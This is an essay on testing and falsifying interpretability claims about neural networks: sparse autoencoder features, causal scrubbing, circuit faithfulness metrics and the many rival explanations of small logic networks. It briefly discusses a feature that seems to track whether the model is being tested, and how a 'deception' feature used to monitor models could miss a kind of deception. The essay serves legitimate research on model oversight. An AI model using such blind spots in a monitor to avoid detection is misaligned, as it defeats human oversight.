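Many researchers suspect that single neurons are the wrong things to describe. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap, so that one neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate them. From the activations a of one layer it computes a much longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild a from the list:

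f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ), â = W_d f + b_d.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction in the layer's activation space. Researchers describe features the same way they describe neurons, usually from the inputs that activate them most.

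Features have exceptions too, although they often look cleaner than neurons. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an autoencoder trained on Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seemed to fire on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word, and feature 1085 fired instead.

Setting feature 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Part of that feature's direction matched the "starts with S" direction, found separately by training a simple classifier on the activations. After that part was removed, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. For this one word, feature 1085 therefore carried the first-letter information in place of feature 6510, which the paper calls absorption.

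The penalty on f explains why. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. The autoencoder can reconstruct this activation with two features, each at a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can give the "short" feature a direction halfway between the two, set that feature to √2, and leave the S feature at 0. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

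Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial case with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the autoencoder learned a unit that fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested on real language models, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates how common it is, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

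Exceptions of this kind are predictable, because when a narrower concept always occurs with a broader one, the feature for the broader concept is likely to fail to activate where the narrower one has its own feature. Predicting which words will get their own feature is harder, so a researcher still has to look for them.

A feature depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30 per cent of their features. Even if a description survives every test, the feature it describes may therefore be missing from another autoencoder trained on the same model and data.

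### Features for reasoning that fire on "wait"

Later work has looked for counterexamples to more ambitious descriptions. Several teams reported finding features for reasoning by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it does not. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the first kind of text also contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words would separate the two kinds just as well.

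Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect such features. Suppose the word "wait" adds a vector of length 1 along a single direction, while everything else about the reasoning adds a vector of the same length spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 along each. If all the directions are perpendicular and λ is 1, the penalty shrinks every entry by 0.5 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The entry for "wait" keeps half its value, and the rest almost disappears. They prove that the surviving share of the spread-out part falls exponentially with the number of directions. Their model of reasoning is deliberately simple, so the proof makes the failure plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

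Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text with no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features fired. For features that did not respond, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was designed to activate them, and reworded passages of reasoning to remove the activation while keeping the meaning. No feature met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

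The inserted words are stronger evidence than the counterexamples written by a language model. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its largest response, which somewhat inflates the percentages. Even so, a feature that fires on a recipe with "wait" in it is a counterexample to "fires only on reasoning". The counterexamples written by a language model also refute the strict descriptions, but a determined search would probably find exceptions to almost any description of a feature, including useful ones.

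We should therefore reject the description "this is a reasoning feature", in the strict sense, for the candidates Ma and colleagues tested. We should suspend judgement on whether the models represent reasoning somewhere, since by their own argument the representation could be spread over many features that each look unremarkable.

### Concepts that never come apart in the data

Sometimes two descriptions of a neuron fit every input that anyone has tried. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron fires exactly when the text mentions a doctor, which is also exactly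 when it mentions a man.

If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias, but if the neuron detects men, the model is doing what Spanish grammar requires. More sentences from the same source would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both fit every sentence. The researcher needs a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who is not. If the neuron fires on both, each description has a counterexample, and "doctor or male" becomes the next hypothesis.

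Lee and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should predict what will happen on data unlike the data it came from. Their other example is a feature for refusing harmful requests, which they say researchers found in chat data but which failed to generalise to web text. The original experiment, reported by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), showed something slightly different. They started from a direction already known to control refusal in a small chat model. They trained one autoencoder on the model's activations on conversations and another on its activations on web text, then checked whether each contained a feature close to that direction.

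The autoencoder trained on conversations had a specific feature for the direction, while the one trained on web text had only a vaguer feature that responded to harmful words such as "bomb". It took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the conversation autoencoder. The web-text autoencoder therefore mostly lacked the right feature, and the experiment did not show a good description of a feature failing on new text. The results are also preliminary, since the experiment used one small model and one autoencoder for each kind of data.

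*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* gives a more direct example. Some features in Google's Gemma 2 models seem to track whether a question can be answered, but they worked inconsistently on datasets from other domains. As with neuron 221, good results on one dataset were weak evidence of good results on another.

### Descriptions scored by rebuilding the activation

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h where a word would normally enter, and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The reconstructor receives only this description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, which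 rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover h.

Nothing in that objective requires readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. They report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

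where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The published versions reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, ask whether this score could ever refute a false description. Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model has decided to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the listed words to find the right vector. If so, deleting the claim about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. The score tests whether the text identifies the activation, which a text can do even if it is wrong about what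 the activation does.

Their example is hypothetical, but some evidence bears on it. Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Among the false claims, deleting those close to the topic raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the score depends partly on how close a claim is to the topic and only indirectly on whether it is true. Nobody ran this test on claims about the model's reasoning, where the objection matters most.

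Šekrst and Geld require that a check be able to refute the explanation, which is Popper's demand applied to the test itself. They acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and checked them with other methods. In one case, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

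That experiment could have failed, so it supports the claim that the activation influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. If editing a clause does not change the reconstruction, the score gives that clause no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, she can use the difference to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

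Even after steering, two descriptions of a state can both fit the results. Anthropic's researchers also reported a state that seemed to be the model's belief that someone was testing it, and the state changed as expected when they made prompts more or less realistic. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. We can accept for now that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but we should suspend judgement about whether it is a belief.

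### What to do after a counterexample

When a description meets a counterexample, a researcher can drop the description, narrow it to certain inputs, or turn it into a claim about rates. Dropping it makes most sense when a simpler description explains both its successes and its failures, as "fires on 'wait'" does for some supposed reasoning features.

Narrowing a description after a counterexample is reasonable when a researcher can specify the new domain without looking at the unit. For example, anyone can test the claim "Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responds most to questions about the meanings of songs" on new Quora questions. This claim is much weaker than the original and gives no reason to expect anything on Wikipedia, but its wording makes that limit explicit. No text can count against the description "Neuron 221 detects song meanings in texts where that is what it represents",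 because the researcher can find out whether a text belongs to the domain only by checking whether the description holds there.

Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues requires that a change make the hypothesis more testable, and it also applies to exceptions added one at a time. "Feature 6510 fires on words that start with S, except 'short'" fits the data but leads to no new test. Absorption is a much better repair because it implies that whenever 6510 misses such a word, some other feature fires that points partly in the "starts with S" direction, and that removing this feature damages the model's spelling. A missed word with no such feature would be a counterexample to the repaired claim.

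Even this repair could be used to explain away counterexamples if any active feature could count as the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues prevent that by setting numerical thresholds for how closely the feature must match the S direction and how far its effect must exceed every other feature's. They chose the thresholds by inspecting their data, so the fairest test of the repair would apply the same thresholds to new autoencoders.

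A claim about rates, such as "fires on at least 60 per cent of colour words", suits most of these units better than an "all and only" claim. It needs a stated collection of inputs and a rule for rejection fixed beforehand, as the earlier sampling example showed. A researcher who picks 60 per cent because she has just observed 64 also needs fresh inputs to test the claim on. Huang and colleagues' 0.64 is a rate for phrases that GPT-3.5 generated, and the rate in ordinary text may differ.

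An average rate also doesn't show which cases fail. A unit that misses one colour word in ten at random can have the same rate as a unit that misses every rare colour. This may not matter much if the unit is used to sort documents that a person will read anyway. Chanin and colleagues worry more about using features to monitor models for bias or deception. A "deception" feature could have an excellent rate and still fail to activate on one kind of deception, because that kind has its own feature.

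## Circuit hypotheses tested by swapping activations

A circuit hypothesis describes how several parts of a network work together, so it makes more predictions than a description of one feature. For example, someone might claim that one part counts the opening brackets in a text, another counts the closing brackets, and a third compares the two counts. If so, the first part's activation should be interchangeable between any two texts with five opening brackets. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general test.

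The networks in this section are mostly transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and a connection wherever one can affect another, and they call a piece of this graph a circuit.

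### Which exchanges a hypothesis permits

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a simpler graph of the computation the network supposedly performs, and a mapping from each step of the computation to a part of the network. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers with a true-or-false label, and parts A, B and C of the network feed into part D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of those checks succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter.

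The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is true, a researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4) and get the same answer. She can't swap B's activation this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. Anything that doesn't matter under the hypothesis can come from any input. This includes C's activation, the third number, and the second number where it feeds into A.

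Causal scrubbing makes all these exchanges together, working backwards from the output. A run on (5, 6, 7) might go like this:

1. D should carry "true" on this input, so the program picks another input at random for which D should carry "true", say (2, 9, 1).
2. On (2, 9, 1), A's check fails and B's succeeds. For A, the program picks an input whose first number is at most 3, say (1, 7, 4). For B, it picks one whose second number is greater than 3, say (6, 5, 0).
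3. A receives the 1, with random second and third numbers. B receives the 5, with random first and third numbers. C's activation comes from a random input.
4. The program computes D from these activations and compares the network's answer with the original label.

Very little of (5, 6, 7) is left, but if the hypothesis is true, the network should still answer "true". Suppose instead that A checks whether the first number is greater than 4. Eventually the program will give A a 4 when A's check should succeed and B's should fail, and the network will wrongly answer "false".

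The program repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. Redwood's researchers report

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the exchanges, L_original is the normal loss, and L_shuffled is the loss when the labels are randomly reassigned. A score of 100 per cent means that the exchanges did no harm on average.

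### Zeros, averages or another input's activation

To test whether a part of a network matters, a researcher has to replace its activation with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a different input. Redwood's researchers prefer resampling because people who say a part "doesn't matter" usually mean that the variation in its activation between inputs is irrelevant. The network may still need that activation to be roughly its normal size. Zeros, and sometimes averages, are values the part never normally takes, so they can do damage unrelated to lost information.

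The choice between resampling and zero ablation can change the conclusion about a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Positions are numbered the same way in every text, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection turns out to be essential.

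Earlier researchers had used this transformer to test three circuit-finding algorithms. The algorithms used resampling, or an approximation to it, but the researchers scored them against a circuit derived from zero ablation, so all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and his coauthors scored them against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

Each circuit is correct for a different claim. The head needs the connection, even though the connection carries the same signal for every text. Nobody knows the program a trained network runs, so researchers have to specify which kind of ablation their claim is about.

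Miller and colleagues also retested the best-known circuit in a language model, which is in GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019. The circuit performs indirect object identification, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who found it, had measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. They replaced whole heads with averages and reported that the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the gap. Ablating single connections instead gave substantially higher percentages, resampling activations instead of averaging them gave lower ones, and some combinations gave results above 100 per cent or below zero. Each result therefore tests the circuit and the ablation method together, which is another case of Duhem's problem.

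### Parentheses and repeated names

Redwood's researchers first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Their earlier work had led them to three claims:

- Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses and that the sequence starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
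- The first two heads read only position 1, which holds the first parenthesis and the overall proportion of opening ones, computed by an earlier head.
- The third head reads every position, and what matters at each is whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

The first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of the performance, the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, and the test of all three claims mixed activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood's researchers concluded that the hypotheses were subtly wrong, either because information also travelled by other routes or because the researchers had not identified the features exactly.

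Their second study was about induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", these heads raise the probability of "ley". An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. On the simplest account of induction, the query is the current token, each earlier position's key is the token just before it, and its value is the token at that position. The head therefore attends to the position just after an earlier "Durs" and copies the "ley" there.

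In a two-layer model, this hypothesis recovered only 35 per cent on web text where copying is likely to help. The researchers then revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and to let queries and values include what the first layer computes from the current position. They also treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token as if they attended to the current token alone. The revised hypothesis recovered 86 per cent.

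The first result refutes the simple account as a full description of what these heads do, but it is harder to say how much the improvement supports the revised hypothesis. The revised hypothesis lets more information through and therefore permits fewer exchanges, so part of the improvement came from ruling out less. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would permit no exchanges and always recover 100 per cent. The revised hypothesis is far from that extreme, and it suggests new tests. If it is correct, the head should copy more reliably after a match of three tokens than after a match of one.

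### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can fail to reject a hypothesis that is importantly false or incomplete. For example, a network may use a rule of thumb and have other heads that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, the suppressing heads only make the network's performance worse. A hypothesis that leaves them out can then score very well, because swapping their activations removes their information and, with it, their harmful effect.

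A similar problem arises when two activations normally vary together and their joint variation adds noise to the output. Swapping them independently reduces the noise, so a hypothesis scores better for leaving out a real correlation. The test also can't distinguish between two properties that always coincide in the data, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example.

Averaging the loss can hide errors as well. Suppose a network adds up three digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone proposes, falsely, that it ignores the final number, so the program exchanges that number freely between inputs. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and removes the error. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes +1 and the error grows to 4. The average error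 is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2,

exactly what it was before, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Comparing the errors input by input would reveal the problem at once, because half of them change. A network that makes no errors is safe from this particular failure, since exchanges can only make it worse.

Redwood's researchers hoped to reduce such failures by letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the detail would change the score most. But the group gave up interpretability research a few months later. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented on the post that its core contribution had been negative results, and that few people adopted the test partly because it makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thought they look bad because they "actually are unimpressive". Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic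 had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

### When does a percentage refute a hypothesis?

Strictly read, a causal scrubbing hypothesis predicts that the permitted exchanges leave the network's performance unchanged. A score of 72 per cent refutes it, as does one of 99 per cent if the shortfall exceeds sampling noise. Redwood's researchers admit that they were inconsistent, because they allowed an exchange only when two inputs agreed exactly but in practice were willing to accept hypotheses with imperfect scores.

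They presumably meant a weaker claim, that the hypothesis is approximately right. Such a claim needs a limit, like the one in "wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs", and they did not set one. We should reject both induction hypotheses as exact accounts and prefer the one that recovered 86 per cent to the one that recovered 35, but we can't accept or reject the claim that either is approximately right until someone sets a limit.

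A percentage can also make a large gap look small. The parenthesis checker's normal loss was 0.0003. If shuffling the labels raised the loss to 1, for example, recovering 72 per cent of the difference would leave a loss of about 0.28, more than 900 times the normal loss.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Say a model rates the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while its circuit gives a gap of 2 points on both. The circuit's total is 4 points out of 5, or 80 per cent, but its scores on the two prompts are 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit than comparing the averages. Its scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.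 The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so the average score supports only a claim about the circuit's average behaviour.

### Six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the percentage with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of the tests are deliberately strict, and each has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

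- **Equivalence.** The circuit scores higher than the full model on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs, so that neither usually beats the other.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection matters. To judge this, the researchers added random connections to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they took one out again. Removing a genuine connection should have a bigger effect than removing at least 90 per cent of the added ones.

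They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The greater-than circuit continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
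| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit fails a test if the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, and passes otherwise. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. The induction circuit's pass on independence is therefore weaker evidence than its fail on equivalence, and an agnostic test might have left independence undecided.

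The equivalence test also doesn't measure how large the differences are. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that does far better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half passes.

Two further tests start from the opposite assumption, that the circuit is no different from a random one, so rejecting the assumption supports the circuit. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits did, even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the whole model. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the model. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, this still held for every circuit except the docstring circuit.

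Damage is an unreliable measure by itself. When the researchers removed components by replacing their activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

These results justify rejecting the claim that the published indirect-object and greater-than circuits contain the whole mechanism and nothing else, since about 20 per cent of the first circuit's connections and half of the second's were dispensable. We can accept for now the weaker claim that both circuits contain parts that matter much more to their tasks than a random selection would.

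### Numerical bars set before the analysis

A researcher who sees the score before choosing a threshold can always call it good enough. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, therefore set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer trained on sequences of three kinds of bracket. The proposed algorithm tracks the nesting depth, matches each closing bracket with an opening bracket of the same kind, and records whether any mismatch has occurred.

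| What the bar measures | Required | Result | Could the network have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the network's answers from the algorithm's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
| Difference between the weights in the specification and the network | Below 0.001 | 0 | No, because McCann built the specification from the network's own weights |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No, because the prediction equals the measurement mathematically |
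| Correlation between predicted and measured losses after removing a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No, for the same reason |

McCann points out that three of the passes were trivial, and reports the first result as a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. The divergence of 0.000174 means that the network typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 99.98 per cent, below the required 99.99. McCann traced most of the shortfall to the depth count, where the network sometimes split its probability between neighbouring depths. Under the rule set beforehand, we should still reject the claim that the network matches the algorithm as closely as the threshold requires.

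The first criterion can detect a bad match. When McCann built a decoy by averaging the output weights for neighbouring depths, the divergence rose to 0.226, nearly a thousand times the genuine network's value on the same sample. But the criterion compares only answers, so meeting it would not have shown that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

The third and fourth bars show that fixing a threshold in advance is not enough. McCann had planned to predict each component's effect from a gradient. Across five networks, those predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, far below the threshold of 0.99. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from the average activation to the actual one. A theorem shows that this sum equals the effect of mean ablation, apart from small numerical errors, so the new measurement was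 certain to meet the unchanged threshold. Researchers should therefore also fix the measurement in advance and check that a false hypothesis could fail it.

The same bars became real tests when McCann applied the first network's specification to four other networks with different random starting weights. Three of the four met the bar for answers, but none came close to meeting the other bars, with weight differences of 0.26 to 0.30 and correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. The specification therefore predicted the other networks' answers fairly well, but not which of their components mattered.

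### Agents that keep a list of refuted hypotheses

Testing circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to do it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a system called HyVE that explains circuits that have already been located. For each component, a language model examines the activations, proposes what the component does, and writes down an intervention and the results that would support or refute the proposal. It then runs the experiment and decides whether the proposal holds. If not, HyVE adds the refuted claim to the instructions for the next round so that the model can propose something different.

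This is close to Popper's picture of conjecture and refutation, if the refutations are sound. Khan and colleagues tested the system on 84 small circuits with known programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it identified the right general role for 79 per cent of components, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it identified the task of 83 per cent of circuits. Detailed descriptions of components were harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

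Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Failures tended to come later, from incomplete test plans, programming errors and hypotheses the models never resolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude. Newer models probably make fewer programming errors, but code that runs without errors can still carry out a badly designed test.

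Keeping a list of refuted hypotheses makes bad tests more harmful. If an ablation shows no effect because another part of the network compensates, the model may record a true hypothesis as refuted and avoid it in later rounds. The system also requires every hypothesis to be marked as supported or refuted. A third verdict, "undecided", would let it keep a hypothesis open and repeat the test with another intervention. Storing the experiment with each refuted claim would also let a person or a later agent re-examine it.

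Khan and colleagues also tested explanations of a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but the explanations were judged against a published analysis, which could itself be wrong.

### Circuit tests in 2026

Researchers still often report results as percentages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) both use mean ablation outside the circuit and report the fraction of the model's performance that remains. But some of the controls have become more demanding.

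A revealing new control is to remove another task's circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks usually hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. Much of what looked like a circuit for a particular task, such as addition, consisted of components that the model needs for almost everything.

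Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered on a typical example recurred in at least half of the examples. When Li and Subramani compared the two search methods on the same task, the heads and blocks chosen by both made up 23 per cent of those chosen by either. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 56 per cent. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a task should therefore be rejected in most of these cases, even if removing the circuit clearly harms the model's performance.

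Scores above 100 per cent also remain a problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes heads that help a model learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model under both resampling and mean ablation, while a random set did far worse. The paper counts the larger circuit as complete within the layers it studied. That circuit seems to contain enough to do the task, but it does not reproduce the model's behaviour, because the heads it leaves out normally reduce the margin. A faithful account would have to include them.

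*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A search through many heads will always find some that look important. The paper's null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable, and its test repeats the whole search under that assumption to measure how large an effect arises by chance. The paper also checks how much the measured effect depends on the replacement activations. It warns that rejecting the null does not show that the chosen heads are the smallest possible set or the only one, so a different circuit might pass the same test.

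## Small logic networks with thousands of incompatible explanations

A language model contains too many candidate circuits to list, so nobody can count how many would pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example is XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR has only four possible inputs, so anyone can verify that a network computes it, but it is much harder to establish how the network does so.

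In this study, an explanation states which algorithm the network runs and which neurons carry out each step. Two explanations count as incompatible if they give different algorithms or assign the same algorithm to different neurons.

### Two ways to search

Researchers can look for the neurons first or the algorithm first. A small worked example shows how they test the results. Take a network with inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons:

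a₁ = A + B, a₂ = A + B, a₃ = max(0, 1.5(A + B) − 1).

It outputs 1 if the score a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ is above 0.5.

| Inputs that are on | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that does the job alone, and then interprets its neurons. The circuit error measures how well the part does the job:

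circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (inputs tested).

If we delete a₁, the score is never above 0, so the remaining circuit always outputs 0. It is wrong on two of the four inputs, so its error is 0.5.

To interpret a circuit, the researcher divides each neuron's activations into "true" and "false" and names the logic gate that this division matches. Here she could count a₁ and a₂ as true above 0.5, which makes each an OR gate (true when at least one input is on), and a₃ as true above 1, which makes it an AND gate (true when both are on). The algorithm is then "OR and not AND". The mapping is consistent if running a step of the network and then translating the activations gives the same result as translating them first and then running the algorithm's step.

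Consistency is a weak requirement, because she can also reverse the roles. If she divides a₁ and a₂ at 1.5 and a₃ at 0.25, then a₁ and a₂ represent AND, a₃ represents OR, and the mapping is still consistent on every input.

An algorithm-first search starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its variables when someone intervenes on them. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but gives one neuron the activation it has on a source input. She makes the same exchange in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

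IIA = (base–source pairs on which network and algorithm agree) / (all pairs).

Suppose both inputs are off in the base and one is on in the source. If a₁ carries OR, the exchange makes OR true and leaves AND false, so the output should be 1. The network's score is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so it does output 1. The same exchange refutes the reversed mapping, in which a₃ carries OR. Under that mapping the output should also be 1, but the score is −1 and the network outputs 0.

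With a₃ mapped to AND, mapping OR to either neuron a₁ or neuron a₂ gives a perfect IIA of 1. Even this network therefore has two perfect but incompatible explanations of where OR is.

### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. In the algorithm-first search, they tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings.

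The researchers then trained many more networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

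Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle. The decline was significant up to four gates and then levelled off. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, have fewer rival explanations. But language models are also much larger, and larger networks had more explanations.

To test a case closer to ordinary use, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could not enumerate the circuits in the large layers, so they searched only the small layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked. The complete network has at least as many, since each of these circuits also works when combined with the full earlier layers.

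### How different the explanations are

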